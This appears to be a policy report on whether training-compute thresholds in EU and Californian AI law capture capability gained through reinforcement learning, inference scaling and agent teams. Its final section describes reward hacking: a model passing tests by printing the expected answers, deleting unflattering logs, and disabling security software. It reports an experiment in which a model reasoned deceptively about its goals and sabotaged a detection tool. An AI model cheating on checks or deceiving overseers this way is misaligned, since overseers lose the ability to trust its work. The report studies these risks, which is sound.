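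Three weeks is about 1.81 × 10^6 seconds, and a B200 can perform roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If all 368 chips ran throughout, the total is:

368 × (1.81 × 10^6) × (2.25 × 10^15) × U ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 × U

Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak performance that a run actually uses, is the hardest input to estimate. At 10 percent utilisation, the run would have used 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 40 percent it would have used 6 × 10^23. A reasonable outsider could therefore be off by a factor of four, while the Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 percent. The uncertainty is greater for RL than for pretraining because chips spend much of their time in RL generating attempts one token at a time, which uses them inefficiently, and some sit idle while the longest attempts finish.

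It is also unclear whether the estimate should include the chips that do the scoring. Chen and colleagues mention using open-weight models as judges during development. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run one. If a quarter of the chips were running judges, leaving them out would cut the estimate by a quarter, which is a smaller problem than not knowing U.

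Thomson Reuters got a large improvement for what it spent. The model's average across the team's benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its score rose from 70.6 to 85.7 on a test of legal work by agents, but fell from 43.9 to 39.9 in coding. A single FLOP total can't describe this change, because the same training made the model much better at legal work and somewhat worse at coding.

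The low price is slightly misleading. Chen and colleagues estimate that the whole development cost was about $40 million, most of it for research and engineering that the team can reuse. Under the Commission's rules, experiments that produced only knowledge do not count toward the model's total training compute.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Whether a company like Thomson Reuters takes on duties in Europe depends on how much it changed the model. Under the European Commission's indicative rule, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission still offered the guidelines containing this rule for download in April 2026, and there is no sign that it has changed the fraction.

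Applying the rule requires an estimate of the original model's training compute. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, and the rule of thumb counts only these active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 models, the base compute is 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 1.2 × 10^24. The Thomson run would exceed that threshold only if its chips ran at about 80 percent of their maximum for three weeks, which is very unlikely.

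The answer could change if the company had no way of knowing or estimating the original compute. The Commission then substitutes a third of a legal threshold:

- If the original model counts as a systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

Even at 10 percent utilisation, the Thomson run's compute is more than four times the lower figure. So a modifier's legal duties can depend on what the original developer chose to disclose.

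For an ordinary model, the new provider only has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it added. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the new provider also has heavier duties, including risk assessment.

The Commission expects that a modification using a third of a model's original training compute will change the model significantly. It set the threshold relative to the original compute because fine-tuning a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one. This approach is fair to small models, but it relies on the assumption that a bigger change needs more data and therefore more compute. RL can change a model a lot with very little data or compute, and DeepSeek's experiment is the best public example.

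### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of R1, by applying RL directly to its base model, V3. DeepSeek scored answers with fixed rules, such as checking whether the final number was correct, so there was no reward model to include in the compute count.

V3 uses 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

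In a 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek reported that the RL training for R1-Zero ran on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. An H800 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Pretraining the base model, V3, took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, at an estimated utilisation of about 35 percent. If utilisation during RL was 30 percent, RL used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3.

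Another way to estimate the compute is to count the attempts. DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or 5.3 million attempts. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter to generate and six more to learn from, so if the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, the total would be only 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Epoch AI gives a much higher figure, one-fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. The chips could not have done that much 16-bit arithmetic in 198 hours, so the figure is probably too high.

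| Method | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of base compute |
|---|---|---|
| Counting attempts, at 8,000 tokens each | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.4% |
| Chip-hours at 30 percent utilisation | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Chip-hours at full 16-bit speed | 3.6 × 10^23 | 11% |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 6.6 × 10^23 | 20% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 50, even though this is one of the best-documented RL runs. In all of them, RL was a small part of the total.

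By Epoch AI's account, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, when RL began, and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. Spending the same compute on more pretraining, an increase of 3 percent, would lower the model's prediction error by less than 0.2 percent, according to the curve that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted in 2020.

Competition mathematics is close to the best case for RL, because a computer can check each answer. R1-Zero also learned to write much longer solutions, so part of the gain depends on using more inference compute on each problem. Training with 3 percent more compute probably wouldn't improve every skill this much. But a computer can also check the results of programming and hacking, and hacking is among the abilities that regulators worry about most.

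Suppose a startup downloads V3 and repeats the experiment. The threshold for modifiers is a third of V3's base compute, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the startup would stay below it on every estimate in the table. At 30 percent utilisation, reaching it would take about a million chip-hours, ten times what DeepSeek used. The total compute, including V3's original training, would also be well below the European and American thresholds. The startup could therefore greatly improve a model that is weak at mathematics without taking on any duty under a compute rule.

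The amount of compute that counts legally might be even smaller. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It's unclear whether this includes the compute used to generate the attempts or only the compute used to train on them.

### What happens as RL gets bigger

R1-Zero was an early and fairly small RL run. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers then increased the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year.

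RL compute can't grow tenfold every four months for long. At that rate, an RL stage that starts at 3 percent of pretraining compute catches up with pretraining in about six months. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with RL at "pretraining scale".

This partly helps compute thresholds. If the coding company used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, its total would double to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator who counts RL would see the increase. But the regulator would still need to know how much ability the extra compute added.

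The most systematic public evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on RL experiments and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute, M is the amount at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Take a model that starts at 10 percent and has a ceiling of 80 percent, with M at 10^23 FLOP and B at 1:

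| RL compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | 16% |
| 10^23 | 45% |
| 10^24 | 74% |
| 10^25 | 79% |

Going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP adds 29 points, while going from 10^24 to 10^25 adds about 6 and takes a hundred times as much additional compute. If real models behave this way, a compute threshold works worst early in RL, when a model can improve enormously while its total training compute barely changes.

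Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its early stages, and a developer could use such a forecast to decide when to test a model. But the researchers had to fit their curve to scores from the run itself, and the level at which scores plateau depends on the training method, so a regulator can't work out the curve from a FLOP count. They also measured success on problems similar to the training problems, so their results don't show how RL affects other skills.

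Pretraining still mattered in their experiments. A larger model exceeded the smaller model's performance ceiling with about a sixth of the RL compute. Epoch AI also says that reasoning training depends on a strong base model, and it expects the most capable models to remain among those trained with the most compute.

Ord's 2025 assessment of RL was less favorable. He estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a hundredfold increase in RL compute improved scores about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. This is consistent with the DeepSeek result, because a model's first RL training can improve it a lot with little compute, even if further gains take much more.

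Epoch AI's main example, a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, also concerns a first large round of RL training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of very hard science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems, with what Epoch AI guesses was less than 10 percent more training compute. It isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also reasoned for longer when answering, so RL doesn't account for all of the improvement.

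Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, agree that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. One of them, Lennart Heim, made the original case for thresholds with Koessler. They would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than match a FLOP figure to a fixed level of ability. This narrower aim is sensible, though a ranking by compute still puts a small model with very good RL too low. They also admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

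### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

R1-Zero's jump is less surprising if the base model could already solve most of the problems and RL only taught it to do so reliably. Researchers have tried to test this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. After RL, it solves 80 of the problems four times out of five and never solves the other 20.

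| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 92% |
| After RL | 64% | 80% |

With one attempt, the RL model looks 64 times better. With 256 attempts, the base model solves more problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions solved more problems when allowed a single attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The base models could also produce the kinds of solution that the RL versions wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made good solutions more likely without teaching the models new ways to reason, whereas distillation from a stronger model did teach new ones.

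One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, especially if it has hundreds of tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) therefore used another model to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. Under this scoring, the RL model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems even with very many attempts. This result depends on how well the checking model can spot bad reasoning.

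*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) argued that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the starting model failed every attempt while the trained model succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. In mathematics, where it was already good, long training sometimes did little to increase the number of problems it could solve when given many attempts.

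These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. RL may mostly sharpen skills that the model learned in pretraining, and build new ones only where pretraining left a gap and RL continues long enough. But all these experiments used much smaller models and much less RL than leading developers now use, so it isn't clear which effect matters more in frontier models.

If RL only brings out abilities a model already has, pretraining compute still limits what the model can do. A regulator could then base the threshold on pretraining compute alone, as Heim and Koessler advised, and set it low enough to allow for whatever RL might bring out. Evaluators could also get an early warning by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at a dangerous task before the developer begins RL.

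If RL adds ability, pretraining compute sets no such limit. A developer could keep training a modest base model until it learned something the base model could never do, and tests of the base model wouldn't reveal it. The regulator would have to count RL compute and require new tests as RL training continued. The modifier rule would also look much too lenient.

Whether RL teaches a model new skills or makes it more reliable at existing ones matters less to someone defending a computer network. Suppose an attack takes twenty steps and the model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. It completes the attack about 12 percent of the time. If RL raises its reliability to 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time. The model may have learned nothing new, but it is far more dangerous, particularly if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

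### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Until December 2026, most public evidence on training efficiency came from open-weight models or outsiders' estimates. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These models include some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less compute, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted.

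EconoTimes, in its report on David Sacks's objections, had associated leading models with about 10^27 FLOP, at least ten times as much. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and "most" leaves room for a few much larger ones, so both figures could be right. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above 10^26 and that several of the Opus models were below it. Other developers may also use more compute for similar results. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures.

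He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which is a broader claim than crediting RL. Some of the improvement came from pretraining, the stage before RL. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of its models' prediction error. That loss has kept falling, as has OpenAI's. This counts against Caputo's suggestion in early 2025 that pretraining might be reaching its limits, although the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute.

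Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers use this loss, along with other measurements, to set limits on their own progress. Loss might reflect improvements in pretraining methods that a FLOP count doesn't. But it doesn't depend on RL, as Kaplan points out. DeepSeek's V3 base model and R1-Zero share the same pretraining and therefore the same pretraining loss, even though the base model solved about 10 percent of the AIME problems and R1-Zero solved 71 percent.

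A compute threshold is easier to adjust for progress from better pretraining than for progress from RL. If better pretraining methods were the only change, Epoch AI argues, policymakers could keep up by revising the threshold periodically. For example, Nesov guesses that new methods let Anthropic get the same results with about a third of the compute. A regulator who believed that could divide the threshold by three. RL has no equivalent correction, because the gain depends on the skill, the base model and how much RL the model has already had.

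McCandlish thinks a rule based only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold could miss capable models. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, even if it has other models above it. The law encourages but does not require the developer to report a critical incident involving the model below the threshold.

He still regards compute as important to AI development, but wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. California may move in that direction. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the administration's November recommendations include independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Tests before and after RL would directly measure how it changes a model's capabilities, which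 regulators now have to guess from total compute.

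## How much capability extra running time and teams of agents add

Part of R1-Zero's improvement came from writing longer solutions, which takes extra compute every time the model runs. A training-compute threshold does not include this compute. If enough of it could make a small model as good as a large one, a developer could stay below the threshold and have customers pay for the extra compute when they run the model.

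A customer of the hypothetical coding model could pay for longer reasoning, many attempts at the same bug or a team of agents. Extra attempts help only if a test can identify a correct one.

An AI agent can cost more to run because its task is larger, without the extra computation making the model any better. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this point, and says that an agent's costs at first grow in proportion to the size of the task. Beyond some size, which depends on how capable the model is, returns level off and each further improvement takes more and more computation.

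### Running a model for longer in use or in training

Who runs the model for longer also matters. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference-at-deployment, the computation used to answer a request, from inference-during-training, in which a developer runs a model at length and then trains on its output.

If a new ability depends on using 100 times more computation per request, the developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. On the first day, the ability can then be used for only 1 percent as many tasks as if it had come from pretraining. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to study them. Stolen or openly published parameters also become less useful to anyone who can't pay for the computation. But Ord makes an exception for someone who needs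 only a few good answers, for instance about how to obtain a biological weapon. That person can afford a lot of computation per answer, so more models become capable enough to help.

Most of this reverses if the extra running happens during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead for better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the process with the improved network. Within 72 hours, the program was winning by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final network played at a professional level without any search.

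If this works for language models, the developer pays for the extra computation once. Every copy, including a stolen one, then has the new ability at the ordinary running cost. Because European law counts this computation as training, Ord worries less about the threshold than about secrecy. A company could go through many rounds before outsiders learned what its best model could do. As he reads the AI Act, oversight starts only when a developer puts the model on the European market.

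In 2025, Ord had not seen any laboratory make the full loop work for language models, and he thought it might stall where a computer can't check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe such a loop either, but found that the conditions for one were in place. Developers are building smaller models for a given amount of training compute, so generating training examples takes less compute.

### How much running time replaces training

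Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute a developer can save by running a model for longer. Using two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which most abilities stop improving. Mathematics and coding improve for longer, so five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can save three to four orders of magnitude of training compute.

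Take a model with 90 billion parameters that a company trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, using about 10^24 FLOP. To match a model trained with 100 times more, it has to make up two orders of magnitude:

| Estimate | Exchange rate | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 2 to 3 orders of inference for 2 of training | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Ord | 1 order of inference for 0.7 of training | 2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.9 orders, or about 700 times |
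| Ruiloba Portilla | 1.4 orders of inference for 1 of training | 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 orders, or about 600 times |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord relies on the same 2023 analysis as Pistillo and Villalobos, which Villalobos wrote with David Atkinson at Epoch AI. Ruiloba Portilla used newer data, published in August 2026, but his rate comes from one comparison on a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 percent, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. At that rate, the model in the example would need about 200 times more inference. Applying a rate measured across a tenfold gap in training compute to a hundredfold gap is also a guess.

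The starting point is also uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos put normal inference for a model of this size at about 10^11 FLOP per request. By the usual rule of thumb, the 90-billion-parameter model takes 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a single token, so a thousand-token answer would take about three orders of magnitude more compute than their figure.

This matters because they want the law to convert extra inference into training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a 10^24 FLOP model that uses 10^15 FLOP per request counts as a 10^26 FLOP model and crosses the European threshold. (They call the increase in inference three orders of magnitude, though it is four.) But 10^15 FLOP is enough for only about 5,500 tokens, or several pages of reasoning, so nearly any reasoning model of this size would count as a frontier model under their rule.

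### Where extra time stops helping

The UK AI Security Institute has run the most careful test of longer running times. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. When its working text grew too long, a model replaced the earlier parts with a summary and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers. Each model tried each task ten times, and in half of those runs it was told whether each answer was right.

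| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

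The software tests already had generous budgets, which partly explains their small gains. That explanation doesn't apply to HealthBench, where more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones of the same total length. Using ten attempts raised the chance of at least one right answer from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath, where the three newest models tested did worse with ten attempts. These figures apply only if someone can recognise the right answer. A hacker usually can, because an attack either works or doesn't, but someone asking for medical advice often can't.

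More time seems to help capable models most. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models generally levelled off early, while later ones kept improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones, the institute's weakly defended test network, before using all of its 100 million tokens. This is a problem for any fixed exchange rate between running time and capability, because a weak model may not be able to use the time it would need to catch up.

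Ruiloba Portilla found something similar in two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On an easier test, the smaller model gained more than the larger one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that RL has enabled models to do tasks they could not do before, however long they ran.

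Hacking is the clearest case where testing with a standard token budget can miss some of a model's ability. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A developer that stopped its tests at a tenth of that limit would have underestimated all ten.

### Teams compared with one agent

In 2025, Anthropic built a research tool in which a lead agent plans a search, sends out several subagents at once and combines what they find. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2 percent higher on an internal research test than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly,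 one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic's teams also typically use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. A single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. On a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens, so the 90.2 percent gain doesn't show whether a team beats a single agent that uses the same number of tokens.

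Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In the other three, they had a coordinator, debated as equals, or did some of both. The researchers kept tools, instructions and computing budgets the same and ran 260 combinations.

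| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The team columns show the change relative to one agent's score. Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3 percent.

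Financial analysis suits a team of agents because one can read company filings while others follow the news or study operations. Making an object in Minecraft doesn't, because a single agent can look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object. The Minecraft team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, then used much of its budget on messages.

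Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. That is a useful rule of thumb, but their statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results not used to fit it. The software and command-line tests had just 20 tasks each, so changes of 2 percent there could easily be due to chance.

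Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect small gains. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M the messages that a team's members write from it, and Y the right answer. Information theory then guarantees that:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Mutual information, written I, measures how much information one thing contains about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so a single agent that made perfect use of the full text would do at least as well as a team relying on summaries of it. But models often miss things in long or cluttered texts, and in those cases a team that splits up the reading may do better.

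Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving the agent and each team the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39 percent and the best team, a pair of debaters, averaged 38 percent. With only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, the debaters led by 37 percent to 29 percent.

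Results with newer models mostly fit this pattern. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that subagents add a small gain at several times the cost. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the hidden tests alone and 77 percent with subagents, but a single agent that checked its own work reached 75 percent for a fraction of the team's cost. In long runs, though, teams overtook a single agent at equal cost unless their code broke. Their more modular code may have helped.

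Better organisation can increase the gains. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent a defined responsibility and has agents review shared work before others build on it. The system raised the pass rate on long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points across three models. In *SwarmBench* (2026), the time a team saved depended on how the lead agent arranged the work rather than how many subagents ran at once.

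Open-ended searches suit teams because one agent can build on another's discovery. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), agents looking for better designs in a physics problem did better when they could share findings than when they worked alone with the same tools and quota. Adding more agents didn't always help much. On one version of the problem, the best score rose from 7.1 with five agents to 10.6 with eighteen, but only to 10.8 with forty-eight. On another version, five agents did slightly better than forty-eight.

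A regulator can therefore learn more about what a team can do from its total computation, and from whether the job divides into separate parts, than from the number of agents, which is a poor guide.

### Who can afford to match a larger model

Suppose the 10^24 FLOP model normally uses 10,000 tokens on a task, and needs 700 times as many to match a model trained with 10^26. It would then use 7 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, per task. Training the larger model would take about 10^26 FLOP more. Running the smaller model for longer therefore takes less computation in total for up to about 80 million tasks.

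A popular assistant can receive that many requests in a day, so its developer would rather train the larger model. Someone who wants to break into a few companies will never make that many. If a million tokens cost $1, each task costs $7 instead of one cent. A business that answers a million customer questions a month would see its bill rise from $10,000 to $7 million, which would ruin it. A criminal could make a thousand attempts at an attack for $7,000, while training the larger model would cost hundreds of millions of euros by the European Commission's estimate.

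Time is a smaller obstacle. At 50 tokens a second, generating 7 million tokens takes about 39 hours, and a team of agents could finish sooner if the work can be divided well. Running subagents and their searches in parallel cut Anthropic's time for complex research by up to 90 percent.

Harder tasks can cost far more at first, but prices fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is a 73-fold fall each year, based on the cost of running a standard set of tests, though his figures vary widely with the method. An ability that only governments and large companies can afford at first may therefore be affordable to a small group a few years later.

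All of this assumes the smaller model can do the task at all. It has the best chance when it already succeeds occasionally and can check its own results, as in finding and exploiting software flaws. If it lacks an essential skill, spending the extra $7 won't help.

When a model is close to a threshold, almost anyone can afford to make it match a larger one. The coding model was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the American threshold. By Ord's rule, ten times the usual inference compute would make it as capable as a model trained at the threshold, and many ordinary customers would pay for that to fix a difficult bug.

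## Whether reinforcement learning creates dangers that tests of size and skill miss

Longer runs and teams of agents increase what a model can do. RL may also lead a model to do things nobody asked for, such as cheating on a test or hiding a mistake. If RL can do this without raising the model's test scores or adding much to its training compute, thresholds based on either measure would not detect the change.

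### Ability and tendency

An ability is something a model can do when a person tries to get it to, while a tendency, which researchers usually call a propensity, is something it often does without being told to. In the Zero Energy range, the AI Security Institute tested an ability by instructing each model to take over part of a network and counting the successes. The result doesn't show how often the same models would break into a network without being told to, for instance to get a file a customer had asked for.

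Evaluators deliberately exclude a model's tendencies from capability tests by switching off its safeguards and telling it to attempt the task. This works for assessing misuse, where a person supplies the intention, but not for assessing harm that starts with the model's own choices. Training compute is an even poorer guide to a model's tendencies.

Existing rules take some account of models' tendencies. The EU's Code of Practice lists them among the sources of risk that developers should consider, and California's SB 53 makes developers report some cases in which a model deceives them. But neither the EU nor California uses tendencies to decide which models to cover.

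Tendencies are also harder to measure than abilities, because one success proves an ability but a rare tendency may never appear in testing. Suppose the hypothetical coding model disables a customer's security software on 1 task in 10,000 because that is the quickest way to finish. An evaluator who watches 3,000 tasks has a 74 percent chance of never seeing this happen. If the company's 20,000 research agents each do 50 tasks a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

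### How a shortcut becomes a habit

Engineers can't score the quality of a repair directly, so they score a substitute, such as whether the program passes its tests. Suppose the coding model can try to fix the bug, which works 30 percent of the time when it tries this. It can also cheat by making the program print the answers the tests expect, which passes 90 percent of the time. At first, it cheats in only 2 percent of attempts.

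To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. Cheating passes three times as often as honest work, so its odds triple every round:

odds of cheating after n rounds = (2 ÷ 98) × 3^n

| Rounds of RL | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that fix the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 31% | 29% |
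| 2 | 16% | 39% | 25% |
| 4 | 62% | 67% | 11% |
| 6 | 94% | 86% | 2% |

This is reward hacking. The score nearly triples while the model almost stops fixing bugs, and the training program can't detect this. A second set of tests, hidden from the model, would expose the problem. The model can still fix 30 percent of the bugs, so training has changed its tendency to fix them rather than its ability.

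The outcome also depends on how often the model cheats at the start of RL. If only 1 attempt in 5,000 had been a cheat, cheating would still have taken over, about four rounds later. If the model had never cheated, training would have had no cheating to reinforce. Researchers at Geodesic call this effect "rich-get-richer" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which studies it with simple mathematical models. Two models can therefore develop different habits from identical RL because their earlier training differed.

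Whether the habit spreads depends on what the model learned. It may have learned a narrow trick, such as printing the expected answers, or a general strategy of working out what the scoring program checks and satisfying that. The two look the same on these tasks and differ only in new settings, where the general strategy might lead an agent to delete a log that makes its work look bad. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how goals carry over, using more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the training tasks drive which goals an agent pursues elsewhere, and these may differ from the goals its designers intended.

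Variety in training may favour the general strategy of satisfying the scoring program. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 10,000 rounds, split evenly among kinds of task that each have their own flaw. The model can practise each narrow trick for 1,000 rounds if there are ten kinds of task, but for only ten rounds if there are a thousand. It can practise the general strategy in all 10,000 rounds in both cases, because that strategy works on every task. In the toy model described in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes this kind of reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

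Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) makes such arguments more formal. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers also tested it on real RL runs.

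That prediction matters because RL is now done at large scale and in varied environments. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), developers train agents in about a million environments, and RL on balance now takes more compute than pretraining. Reflection AI, for example, pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 chips for less than four weeks, then trained it with RL on 10,500 chips for four weeks.

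But training across varied environments equally reinforces doing the task as its designers intended, because that also earns reward wherever the scoring is sound. The advantage of reward-seeking depends on how often the scoring is wrong, and developers can make scoring errors less common.

### Anthropic's 2025 experiment on the spread of misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, mostly through documents describing them. They then trained it with RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. One of these methods was to make the program exit early with a success signal.

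The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained deceptive reasoning, with plans to appear well-behaved while pursuing something else. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training, based on chat-like conversations, made it behave well in chats but not when it acted as an agent.

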